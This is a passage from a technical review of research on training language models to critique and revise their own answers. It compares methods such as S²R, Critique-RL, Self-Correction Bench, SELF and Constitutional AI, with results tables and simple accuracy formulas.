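| 3 and 7 | 4% | 1% | 4% | 72% |
| 3 and 9 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 34% |

A model trained to imitate retries did very well on numbers about as long as those in training but failed on longer ones. Both this model and one trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their right answers. After a wrong answer, the model trained with reinforcement learning tried again about 40% to 60% of the time, even on the hardest problems, while the imitating model's retry rate fell towards zero as problems got harder.

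Zhao and colleagues predict accuracy with a formula equivalent to the one used earlier for the Critique Fine-Tuning model, which started again whenever it rejected its answer. Suppose a model solves 20% of problems at the first attempt, rejects half of its wrong answers and keeps all its right ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%

which is close to the reinforced model's 34% on the hardest problems. The same model would score 20% without judging its answers at all. Much of its lead over the fine-tuned model on those problems therefore came from better first attempts, although the paper attributes its advantage on unfamiliar problems mainly to better decisions.

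The experiment also changes two things at once. The model trained with reinforcement learning received a reward and learned from its own fresh attempts, while the fine-tuned model had neither. The results fit the hypothesis but don't show which difference mattered, and they come from one small model on one arithmetic task.

### Fine-tuning as a starting point

One reply to these criticisms is to limit what fine-tuning is used to teach. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses fine-tuning only to get the model into the habit of checking its answers, then uses reinforcement learning to make the checks reliable.

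Each of their fine-tuning examples contains up to four attempts at a problem, with a written check after each attempt. The last attempt is correct. The failed attempts come from the model being trained, and harder problems get more of them. As in SELF, the model reads the failed attempts but does not learn to write them. Each model needed only 3,000 to 5,000 examples.

Ma and colleagues considered having the model check an answer either by solving the problem again and comparing answers, or by trying to verify the answer without re-solving the problem. In a test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solving again caught 57% of wrong answers and rejected 9% of right ones, while verification caught 68% and rejected 17%. They chose verification because it was less biased towards approval. By the gain formula, though, solving again could suit a strong model better, since it rejects only about half as many right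 answers.

Next came reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems. One version rewarded only the final answer, and another rewarded every correct attempt and every correct check. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 35.3% | 35.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.7% | 42.4% | 59.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards for final answers | 40.3% | 44.1% | 62.4% |
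| Fine-tuning, then rewards for every attempt and check | 38.2% | 44.2% | 62.0% |

Fine-tuning produced by far the largest gain, 23.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but that gain is weak evidence of self-correction. This base model had not learned to follow instructions, and its developer's own instruction-tuned version scored 59.9%. Llama 3.1 8B, which could already follow instructions, gained 0.1 points from fine-tuning and 3.6 more from rewards for final answers.

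Ma and colleagues also directly measured how well Qwen2.5-Math-7B checked and corrected its answers. After reinforcement learning, the model judged its answers more accurately, corrected more of the wrong ones, and changed fewer right ones to wrong ones. Some of this improvement could come from the additional training problems.

They also tried offline reinforcement learning, which reuses answers collected in advance instead of having the model write new ones throughout training. Qwen2 7B then averaged between 44.1% and 44.3%, the same as before, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged between 61.2% and 61.6%, about a point lower. Generating new answers throughout training was therefore not essential once the model had a reward to learn from.

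### Rewarding the verdict

When training also improves a model's first answers, it is hard to tell how much of the overall improvement comes from self-correction. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training a separate critic and keeping the model that answers and revises fixed. Both start from the same base model, so this is close to self-correction.

They first fine-tuned the critic on 6,000 critiques written by a model from the same family, filtered by whether the revision succeeded. They then compared further fine-tuning on the critic's own successful critiques with several kinds of reinforcement learning. The table shows revised accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, with the share of correct verdicts in brackets. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

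| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first answers only | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 51.8% (67.6%) | 78.8% (79.4%) | 59.4% (68.7%) |
| Fine-tuned again on its own successful critiques | 54.1% (69.7%) | 80.5% (81.0%) | 57.9% (72.2%) |
| Retroformer, rewarded for revisions | 52.3% (68.0%) | 80.8% (77.1%) | 63.4% (70.6%) |
| CTRL, rewarded for revisions | 53.9% (71.4%) | 81.4% (83.4%) | 65.0% (71.7%) |
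| Critique-RL, rewarded for verdicts and revisions | 58.4% (85.2%) | 87.7% (90.4%) | 65.8% (78.1%) |

Imitation does not always fail. The supervised critic was useful on MATH and GSM8K, but it lowered accuracy on AQuA by four points. Its verdicts on AQuA were right 68.7% of the time, but a critic that approved every answer would have been right 63.4% of the time.

When the reward depended only on the revised answer, neither reinforcement learning method clearly beat repeated fine-tuning on MATH. In preliminary tests of such rewards, Xi and colleagues found that rewarding a correct final answer, or an improvement over the first one, made the critic suggest too few changes, so it fixed few errors. When most of the reward was for turning wrong answers into right ones, the critic suggested too many changes and often made right answers wrong.

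Critique-RL therefore begins by rewarding the critic only when its verdict is correct. A second stage also rewards correct revisions, while keeping a smaller reward for the verdict and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic. For a 3B model on MATH, accuracy after revision was 48.6% with the full method, 47.6% without the first stage, and 47.3% without the second stage's verdict reward and penalty.

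These differences are small, and the researchers reported the best results from each training run, which somewhat inflates the scores. The rise in correct verdicts is much larger, from 67.6% to 85.2% for the 7B model on MATH, so a model of this size could learn to judge answers far better than it had by imitating critiques.

### Correcting too readily

Fine-tuned models in SCoRe's experiments changed their answers too little, but *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (August 2026) argues that other fine-tuned models may change theirs too much. Its method trains models on individual steps instead of whole answers. In the first stage, the model learns to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one. In the second, the text already contains a wrong step, and the model learns to prefer flagging and fixing it to continuing without a correction. In one version, GPT-4o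 also explains the error.

The paper describes this as reinforcement learning, but it is a form of preference optimisation, because the model learns from 8,416 prepared pairs and does not write new answers during training. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with two earlier methods for comparison:

| Method | MATH | GSM8K | Wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEMMA, fine-tuned on corrected errors | 48.5% | 83.3% | 49.9% |
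| S²R | 48.7% | 84.4% | 54.6% |
| Step-level training | 51.0% | 86.7% | 33.2% |
| Step-level training with explanations | 51.7% | 87.1% | 35.9% |

The earlier methods flagged more wrong steps but solved fewer problems. The study suggests that supervised fine-tuning had taught their models to follow a template for correction instead of fixing real errors. In one example problem, each of 11 players passes to each of the other 10 three times, so the team makes 11 × 10 × 3 = 330 passes. The LEMMA model reached 330 while checking its work, then reverted to its earlier answer of 165. The S²R model also answered 165, repeated the same faulty argument as a check, and accepted the answer.

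That explanation is a conjecture, and the comparison doesn't test it well. S²R includes reinforcement learning, so it isn't a purely supervised method. Ma and colleagues themselves reported 87.3% on GSM8K for the same base model, higher than either version of the step-level method, though evaluation details may differ. The study also defines its "self-correction rate" as the share of self-corrected solutions that are right, but elsewhere uses the term for how often a model corrects itself. Most importantly, it doesn't report how often each model flagged correct steps as wrong, which would show whether a model corrects too readily.

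### Data, filtering or reward

None of these studies varies the source of the mistakes, the filter and the reward one at a time, but practice on the model's own mistakes seems to be important. Training on pairs taught Gemini to repair another model's programs, but it did not get better at repairing its own. Practice on its own mistakes wasn't enough either, since researchers also trained Gemini on its own successful corrections, collecting new ones in each round. Even reinforcement learning on fresh answers collapsed when it rewarded only the second answer.

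Filtering mostly affects how willing a model is to change an answer, much as the share of corrections did in TriPosT. That doesn't help much if the model can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

The reward is the most likely explanation for the difference, provided that it depends on how well the model judges answers. SCoRe's bonus penalises changing a right answer to a wrong one, and Critique-RL rewards correct verdicts. Rewarding only the final answer had mixed results. It improved the checks in S²R, where the model had already learned to verify each attempt, but mostly improved first answers in the reasoning models that Kang and colleagues studied.

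SCoRe provides the closest thing to a direct comparison, in a test that replaced its second stage of reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on successful corrections. Revision still gained 2.2 points, or 11 problems, compared with 22 problems for the full method. Imitation could therefore preserve some of the revision skill that reinforcement learning had already taught. Self-Distillation Zero later improved revision with fine-tuning alone, but in that test the model was told which of its answers were wrong, so it did not have to judge this itself, which is the skill imitation seems to teach least well.

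## How far the skill carries to a model's own errors and to new tasks

Critique training uses a particular set of mistakes and subjects, often with outside help such as a known answer. The trained model then has to work on its own mistakes without that help, in subjects the training data may not cover. Each of these changes could weaken or eliminate the skill. Much of the evidence comes from studies that only observed existing models, and such studies can show where the skill stops but not whether training could extend it.

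### The same mistake in two places

Kumar and colleagues found that training taught Gemini to repair another model's programs but not its own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) ruled out one possible reason, that a model lacking the knowledge to avoid a mistake may also lack the knowledge to recognise it. Tsui showed models the same mistake in two places. In the simplest example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is. In one version, the user's message adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the model's own reply begins with that statement, and the model continues from there. The model corrects the user but not its own reply.

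The difference between the two versions is the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. A blind spot of 0 means the position of the mistake makes no difference, and a blind spot of 1 means the model never recovers from a mistake in its own answer.

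Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K solutions in which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 mathematics solutions with genuine mistakes by a language model. These are the average accuracies of 14 open models that answer without a long chain of thought:

| Where the mistake appears | Trivial questions | GSM8K solutions | Solutions with genuine mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
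| Model's own answer | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's own answer, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. It corrected 99.7% of the trivial mistakes in the user's message but 42.7% of those in its own answer.

Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The models therefore already had most of the ability to correct these mistakes but did not use it.

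The models had not written the mistakes in their answers, so the blind spot measures the effect of a mistake's position in the conversation, not of who made it. Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's message. The models then reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 9.9% of its own mathematical mistakes, compared with 65.2% of the mistakes inserted into GSM8K solutions. Some of its own mistakes were on olympiad problems, but excluding the two hardest sources raised the figure only to 12.4%.

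Tsui treats these figures as a lower limit on the share of mistakes the models had the knowledge to catch. The figures also suggest that removing the blind spot would fix only a minority of real mistakes in models this small. The rest still raise Huang and colleagues' question of why a capable model doesn't answer correctly in the first place.

### What fine-tuning did to the blind spot

Tsui suspected that ordinary training data causes the blind spot, because people rarely publish answers in which they make a mistake and then fix it. In five common fine-tuning sets, the median example contains none of the words, such as "Wait" or "However", that often introduce a correction. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other.

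To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of these reasoning texts, which contain mistakes and corrections. The blind spot fell by 76%. The accuracies behind that figure show what changed:

| Where the mistake appears | Trivial questions | GSM8K solutions | Solutions with genuine mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message, before training | 79.7% | 65.2% | 18.1% |
| User's message, after training | 67.8% | 55.6% | 29.5% |
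| Model's own answer, before training | 13.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Model's own answer, after training | 61.9% | 36.3% | 23.2% |

Accuracy on mistakes in the model's own answer rose sharply on all three sets, but accuracy on mistakes in the user's message fell on two of them, which also makes the blind spot smaller. If accuracy on the user's mistakes had stayed at its original level, the remaining blind spot would be 22% instead of 9% on the trivial questions, and 44% instead of 35% on GSM8K. Most of the improvement is real, but the 76% figure somewhat overstates it.

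The result is also evidence that the skill transfers between subjects. Over 98% of the training texts came from non-mathematical collections, because Tsui had excluded long texts and the mathematical ones were mostly long. The model still became much better at recovering from mathematical mistakes. Tsui compared the same model before and after training, so the training caused the change. It probably taught a general habit of reconsidering, because these texts could hardly have taught the model much mathematics.

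It is less certain whether the corrections themselves caused the reduction. Tsui ran a control on a version of the same data and attributes a large share of the reduction to the error-correction content. But the solutions in the control still ruled out wrong multiple-choice options one by one, which is itself a kind of trial and correction.

A more serious limitation is that every test case contains a mistake, so the benchmark measures how often a model flags and repairs wrong answers (*h* and *s* in the gain formula) but not how often it flags and spoils right ones (*f* and *d*). A model that had learned to treat all its answers as wrong would do well. This matters because other models trained on corrections, such as Gemini in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, spoiled more of their right answers after training. Tsui's tests of the fine-tuned model also used mistakes it hadn't made itself,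 so they don't show whether it catches more of its own.

### Two routes to a correction

Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the end of each mistake, once with the mistake in the model's answer and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the differences. The average difference is a direction in activation space that reflects whose turn the text belongs to.

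Tsui subtracted this direction while Llama processed a mistake in its own answer, so that the model would treat the mistake as the user's. This raised accuracy on GSM8K solutions from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size left it at 1.9%. The direction also worked on the other two sets, although Tsui had computed it from GSM8K solutions alone. The model's internal record of who is speaking therefore helps determine whether it corrects a mistake.

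This is only part of the explanation, because accuracy was still far below the 65.2% reached when the mistakes were in the user's message. Adding "Wait" also works, yet it barely moves the activations along this direction. Tsui suggests that models learned from their original training text that words like "Wait" tend to come before rechecking. It is unclear which of these two mechanisms fine-tuning strengthens. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) proposes a mathematical model of why the blind spot arises and when a prompt can overcome it.

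### Models reviewing answers they really wrote

In ordinary self-correction, the model reviews a complete answer that may be right. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, tested six models this way on eight sets of questions, five in mathematics and three multiple-choice. Each model answered, then criticised and corrected its own answer. It also corrected solutions by other models, half of which were right. These are the average accuracies:

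| Model | First answers | After self-critique | After correcting other models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Self-critique made five of the six models worse. On a typical test, most of them corrected fewer than 5% of answers and changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The losses were concentrated in two sets of multiple-choice science questions, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-STEM. Without those, the average change for the five models ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math fell from 86.3% to 50.7% on MMLU-STEM, a drop so large that the way the model formatted its revised answers may be partly responsible.

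OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was the exception. Tang and colleagues suggest that its design or training may suit it to self-reflection, but its biggest gains came on two tests where its first answers had scored unusually low. It first scored 20.1% on college mathematics, where every other model scored at least 40%, and 68.1% on ARC, a set of school science questions where the others scored at least 86%. After self-critique, it scored about the same as they did. Many of its first answers may have been incomplete or unreadable, a problem Chen and colleagues found in other tests of revision. Without these two tests, o1-mini's average gain of 3.3 points becomes a loss of about 2.9.

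All six models raised the accuracy of other models' solutions above the initial 50%, and on easy tests they corrected far more of other models' mistakes than of their own. But four of the six got fewer questions right this way than by answering the questions themselves. This suggests that they may not be better at judging other models' work. They may have corrected more of those mistakes mainly because they could already solve the problems, whereas they had just failed to solve the ones they got wrong themselves.

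In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) more directly compared how models judge their own reasoning with how they judge other models' reasoning, using questions about speech, music and other sounds. Six models wrote 3,872 chains of reasoning. Two AI models marked each step as right or wrong, and people checked a sample of the marks and settled disagreements. The six models then had to find the wrong steps in their own chains and in one another's.

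Four of the six models judged their own reasoning less accurately than the other models' reasoning. The difference was largest for Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1, the best open critics overall. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model's reasoning and its criticism share the same weaknesses, so the critic accepts the assumptions that led to the mistake. Another possible explanation is that stronger models make subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any critic to detect. The comparison doesn't adjust for this. The medical study by Jin and colleagues did adjust for errors that every judge misses, and it still found that models favour their own wrong answers.

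*RealCritic* and the audio benchmark describe the problem, but they trained no models, so they don't show the effect of training. In SCRIT, training helped far more with other models' wrong solutions than with the model's own.

### From English to Korean

A model that can correct itself in English may not be able to do so in another language. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models school mathematics problems with a student's solution cut off at the first mistake, then added a word such as "wait" and let the model continue. Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 67.8% of the time in English and 34.7% in Korean. The larger Qwen2.5 32B had a smaller gap, with 82.4% in English and 68.6% in Korean.

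Reinforcement learning on Korean problems did not close the gap. The researchers collected 100 problems that a model had failed from each of two test sets, GSM8K and MATH, and gave the model's wrong solutions to its trained version. The trained Llama corrected 4% of its GSM8K solutions and 6% of its MATH solutions.

The researchers then tried fine-tuning first. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote up to 1,000 solutions containing a mistake and its correction, each of which begins in English, continues in a mixture of the two languages and ends in Korean. The researchers compared several ways of training on these solutions. One of them changed only 100 neurons (small computing units in the network) that are important for processing Korean. These are some of the results for Llama before reinforcement learning:

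| What the training changed | GSM8K in Korean | MATH in Korean | Students' solutions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.5% | 31.2% | 34.7% |
| A small set of added weights | 69.1% | 40.4% | 35.1% |
| The model in general, by further pre-training | 74.5% | 44.9% | 41.0% |
| 100 Korean-related neurons | 74.9% | 47.3% | 43.2% |

With the small set of added weights, the model got much better at answering but not at correcting, much like the models in *Critique Fine-Tuning*. Even with the best method, it scored almost 25 points lower on corrections than it did in English.

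Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect after the neuron training. Llama now corrected 60% of its failed GSM8K solutions and 71% of its failed MATH solutions. Qwen2.5 7B went from 7% to 53% on GSM8K and from 10% to 70% on MATH, but Qwen3 8B only went from 2% to 4% on GSM8K. Kim and colleagues attribute this exception to the model already solving most GSM8K problems, which hardly explains the result because they had chosen problems it had failed.

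The fine-tuning very probably caused the improvement, because the same reinforcement learning worked so differently with and without it. This fits *S²R*, where fine-tuning also prepared the model for reinforcement learning. But it isn't clear that the corrections were the important part. Solutions that moved from English to Korean without any mistakes might have connected the two languages just as well, but there was no comparison with them. The test also used only wrong solutions, so it couldn't detect whether the model had become too willing to change its answer.

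### New objects in pictures

Image generation makes it easier to separate judging from revising, because different models can do the two jobs. In Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues' *LEDGE* (2026), a generator draws a picture from a description, a critic lists its errors, and an editor revises it. The descriptions come from GenEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether a picture has the required objects, numbers, colours and positions. If a picture has two handbags instead of four, the program's report is enough to work out the correct instruction, which is to add two more.

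The researchers used such reports to label 1,530 training pictures automatically, then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, to produce the right list of edits. The share of faulty pictures that it diagnosed exactly rose from 33.3% to 70.8%, and the share of correct pictures for which it proposed edits fell from 22.0% to 6.5%. Critique training improved both *h* and *f*, whereas models trained only on corrections often fail to improve both. One reason may be that the training set included correct pictures labeled "keep", which the researchers repeated so that they weren't too rare.

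They then tested several sources of instructions on the same 2,212 pictures by Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old image generator, with the same editor. Of these pictures, 1,324 were faulty:

| Source of the instructions | Pictures repaired | Pictures spoiled | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 42.2% |
| One general instruction for every picture | 246 | 63 | 49.9% |
| Untrained critic | 226 | 23 | 50.9% |
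| Trained critic | 420 | 18 | 59.4% |
| Correct instructions | 512 | 0 | 64.3% |

Better judgement almost doubled the number of repairs. But even with correct instructions, the editor failed to repair 61% of the faulty pictures. It was worst at counting, where it repaired 38 of 201. On a smaller sample, generating a new picture fixed about as many counting mistakes as editing did. Training the critic further would help little with such cases.

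The training pictures involved only 20 kinds of object, and 65% of the test pictures included none of them. Agarwal and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to new kinds of object and to a second editor. The trained critic also helped with pictures by a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It raised the score from 72.0% to 76.0%, compared with 74.1% for the untrained critic and 81.2% for correct instructions. The trained critic closed about 27% of the gap between the untrained critic and correct instructions, compared with 63% for the generator whose mistakes it had trained on.

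Training caused these gains, since the pictures and the editor stayed the same. A small human evaluation ranked the critics in the same order but suggested a smaller improvement than the program's scores did. The new tasks were also close to the old ones, because GenEval's descriptions follow fixed templates. The experiment doesn't test how well a model critiques its own mistakes, because the critic never judges its own pictures.

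### Without the answer at hand

Several methods described earlier give the critic a correct solution while it writes the training examples, in the hope that the student will learn to do without one. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, examined whether this works in on-policy self-distillation, where a student model answers a question and a fixed copy of the same model acts as the teacher. The teacher is given a worked solution that the student is not, and predicts each next token of the student's answer. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. If the student makes a mistake, the teacher's predictions should steer it back towards a correct answer.

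Seeing the solution helped the teacher in tests with Qwen3 models of three sizes. On problems that the 8B model had failed in all 12 attempts, its accuracy rose from 0% to 58.6% when it could see the solution, though a third of these correct answers closely copied the solution. When the teacher had to continue from a partial answer containing a mistake, it recovered 88.5% of the time with the solution and 63.0% without it.

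However, teachers with the solution flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of faulty partial answers when asked whether the work was correct so far. The two larger models flagged fewer with the solution than without it. Some replies were unreadable and counted as wrong, but too few to explain such low figures. The teachers seem to have carried on from the solution without working out where the student had gone wrong. Many of the critiques in earlier sections have the same weakness.

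The researchers also ran a pilot experiment to test directly whether training improves unaided correction. They trained the 4B and 8B models on verified corrections, then tested them without the solutions. The models learned to predict the corrections, but no variant became better at recovering from a partial answer containing a mistake. Some variants did slightly better than ordinary self-distillation when starting a problem from the beginning, but larger amounts of correction data sometimes lowered accuracy more broadly.

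A skill can also stay tied to the conditions in which a model learned it. Qwen3 models can answer directly or write a long chain of thought first, using the same weights. Qwen3-32B had learned to correct mistakes through training in long reasoning. In Tsui's tests, it recovered from 89.4% of mistakes in its own answer when it wrote a chain of thought, but from only 4.5% when it answered directly. Adding "Wait" raised the direct-answer rate to 79.3%. Tsui did not try to remove the difference by training.

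Qiu and Agarwal did improve direct answers through training, and these were their largest gains. The teacher predicted the tokens of the student's answers with its chain-of-thought mode switched on, while the student practised answering directly. To find out what the worked solutions contributed, they repeated the training with a teacher that saw only the problem. The 4B student then scored 15.2 points higher than it had with the teacher that also saw the solutions, and the 8B student scored 8.6 points higher. The gain therefore came from the teacher's chain-of-thought mode rather than the solutions, which had, if anything, held the students back.

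## Using the trained skill for self-improvement

SELF's critique training was preparation for a second stage, in which the model improves by training on its own corrected answers. GPT-4's critiques first taught Vicuna to judge and revise. Lu and colleagues then had Vicuna produce new training data by itself:

1. Vicuna answers a question that is not in GPT-4's corpus.
2. It critiques its answer and writes a revision.
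3. It judges the revision and keeps it only if the verdict is "correct". A revised reply to a conversational request needs a rating of at least 7 out of 10.
4. The researchers fine-tune Vicuna on the revisions it kept, together with GPT-4's corpus. The next round starts with the resulting model.

The first round for mathematics used 4,000 questions left over from GSM8K's training set and 1,000 from SVAMP's. For the next two rounds, the researchers generated 10,000 and 15,000 new questions by giving a language model a few examples to imitate. The method never uses known answers.

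On the revisions that Vicuna kept, the loss is −log P(y′ | x), where x is the question and y′ is the revision. This loss leaves out the first answer and the critique, so Vicuna learns to write directly what it previously reached only by revising. On GPT-4's corpus, the loss keeps the critique and revision terms from the first stage, so Vicuna continues to train on both skills.

### What a round can pass on

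If we ignore the filter, the first loss is smallest when the new model's first answers have the same probabilities as the old model's revised answers. A new model that reached this minimum would score the same on its first answers as the old model did after revising. If revision didn't raise the old model's score, the new model's first answers would be no better than the old model's first answers.

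Suppose each round of training gives the model the whole gain from revision, and its skill at judging and correcting stays at the invented values used in the first section. By the gain formula given there, a model that starts at 25% accuracy reaches 33.3%, 39.6% and 44.3% in three rounds, with each round closing about a quarter of the remaining distance to the break-even point of 59%. To get past 59%, the model would have to become better at judging or revising, and training on finished answers doesn't directly teach either.

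These are SELF's results on GSM8K, for the main run and for a run with a larger GPT-4 corpus:

| Run and round | First answers | Revised answers | Benefit of revising | Rise in first answers in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, before self-training | 25.39% | 28.28% | 2.89 | 2.28 |
| After round 1 | 27.67% | 29.34% | 1.67 | 0.99 |
| After round 2 | 28.66% | 29.87% | 1.21 | 0.98 |
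| After round 3 | 29.64% | 31.31% | 1.67 | |
| 7,500-question run, before self-training | 31.23% | 32.98% | 1.75 | 4.20 |
| After round 1 | 35.43% | 36.22% | 0.79 | 2.44 |
| After round 2 | 37.87% | 38.12% | 0.25 | |

The main run fits the argument well. The accuracy of first answers rose in every round but never quite reached the previous round's revised accuracy. The version with GPT-3.5 as labeller also fits, since revision added only 0.38 points and a round of self-training raised first-answer accuracy by 0.27 points.

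In the larger run, however, first answers were more accurate than the previous revised answers, by 2.45 points and then by 1.65. The same happened on SVAMP in all three rounds of the main run. Something besides revision must have helped, perhaps the filter or practice on more questions. By the end of the larger run, revision added 0.25 points, or about three problems. Lu and colleagues suggest stopping when revision no longer helps, but they ran only two rounds here, so the results don't show whether progress would have stalled in a third.

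Working in rounds helped slightly, with Vicuna getting about 16 more problems right on its first answers. Those answers scored 29.64% after three rounds, compared with 28.40% when Vicuna answered all the questions at once and trained only once.

### Filtering by the model's own verdict

Vicuna's filter raised the share of right answers in its first round of training data from 29.89% to 44.10%, so most of the answers it trained on were still wrong. Training on the kept answers gave a test score of 27.67%, compared with 26.90% without the filter. A 14-point improvement in the data therefore raised the model's score by less than one point.

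One reason is that filtering cut the data from 4,000 examples to 1,800. Another is probably that Vicuna wrote only one revision per question. A filter can then raise the data's average accuracy just by dropping hard questions, without giving the model a better answer to any question. To get better answers, the model would need to write several for each question and keep the good ones.

Training on mostly wrong answers still helps because the wrong answers were Vicuna's own, so imitating them changed little. Wrong answers to the same problem also tend to differ from each other, while the right answers agree.

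A more capable model can have the opposite problem and reject too few of its answers. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a model that alternates between reasoning and criticising its reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, it judged only 4% of its answers wrong when 29% were. Even if all its rejections were correct, filtering would raise the accuracy of its data only from 71% to 74%. Reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate critiques raised the share it rejected to 21%, so filtering could give data that is at most 90% correct.

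A model can also learn to judge answers well without learning to revise them well. In preliminary tests on the 2025 AIME problems, *RefCritic* (2025) reports that supervised training raised the accuracy of a Qwen critic's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%. Accuracy after revision, however, was 15.0%, compared with 14.5% for self-critique without the training. A model like this would gain almost nothing from training on its revisions, but it could still gain by answering many times and keeping the answers it approves. Self-training may therefore remain useful after revision stops helping.

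### Keeping the critique data

SELF includes GPT-4's corpus in every round because further training can make a model lose skills that the new data doesn't cover. Lu and colleagues tested this by continuing to train the prepared Vicuna for one round. With the corpus included, it scored 27.22% on first answers and 28.43% after revision. Trained only on its own answers, it scored 24.87% and 25.85%, lower than before the round began. The main run instead restarted the fine-tuning each time on all the data, which worked slightly better than either.

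The researchers call this stage "self-evolution", which somewhat overstates the model's independence. GPT-4 judges nothing new after the first stage, but the model trains on GPT-4's earlier critiques again in every round.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) uses the loop without any critique training. The researchers give an assistant trained only to be helpful prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. They then prompt it to critique each reply according to a written principle and revise it, and they fine-tune a model on the revisions alone. The fine-tuned model's first answers benefit from the revisions, but it never learns to write critiques, so it gains no new skill for a further round. The method doesn't need that skill because its next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model compares pairs of replies using the same set of principles. This works if the starting model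 can already apply a principle when asked. Vicuna couldn't do the equivalent for mathematics, since prompting it to revise made its answers worse.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied self-training without revision. A model answers each question 128 times, judges every answer, and trains on those it approves. They define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the approved answers minus that of all the answers. For any one question, the accuracy of the approved answers is given by the earlier formula for a model that starts again whenever it rejects its answer. If the model is right 60% of the time (a), and rejects 50% of its wrong answers (h) and 10% of its right ones (f), then 73% of the approved answers are right and the gap is 13 points. One round of training raises accuracy by the gap, plus or minus an error that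 depends on how closely the new model imitates the approved answers.

Under the formula, progress stops when the gap is zero. This happens when h equals f, because the verdicts then carry no information. It also happens when a is 0 or 1, because filtering can't help a model that always answers a question the same way, however good its judgement.

In experiments with Qwen 1.5 models from 7B to 72B on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. The models' answers also became less varied. The models were more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

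SELF's results show a sign of the same thing. Taking the most common of several answers can help only if the answers differ. This raised the untrained Vicuna's accuracy by 3.13 points, but the gain fell to 1.21 points after training on GPT-4's revised answers and to 0.23 after three rounds of self-training.

The gap varies with the task and the model. On factual questions it stayed below one point even for Qwen 2 72B, since a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either. Qwen 2 72B solved 8.8% of small Sudoku puzzles and gained 17 points by filtering, while the smaller Qwen 2 models gained nothing. Llama 2 7B and models with half a billion parameters had no gap on mathematics with nearly every method of judging.

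This helps explain what the first stage of SELF contributes. Vicuna is about as weak as the models that had no gap, but GPT-4's critiques gave it one, which the second stage then uses up.

Song and colleagues also warn that measured progress can include gains unrelated to better judgement. After the first round, two of their models improved by more than the gap allowed because they had learned to present the final answer in the required form. The same effect could explain some of the overshoot in SELF's larger run, although Vicuna had probably already learned the form from GPT-4's corpus.

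### Preferring revisions to first answers

Self-Refinement Tuning uses the model's first answers as well as its revisions. Hu and colleagues gave their critique-trained Tulu2 models 75,000 new instructions. Each model answered, critiqued, revised and scored its own work, and the researchers discarded revisions that the model scored below the original. About 63,000 pairs remained. They then applied direct preference optimisation, whose loss for one pair is

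loss = −log σ( β · [ log P(y′ | x) / P₀(y′ | x) − log P(y | x) / P₀(y | x) ] )

Here y is the first answer, y′ is the revision, and P₀ is the probability under the model before this stage. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the revision becomes more probable, relative to the first answer, than it was before this stage. Supervised fine-tuning on revisions would only train the model towards y′, while this loss also trains it away from y.

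| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | | 35.7% → 34.2% | 74.4% → 68.2% |
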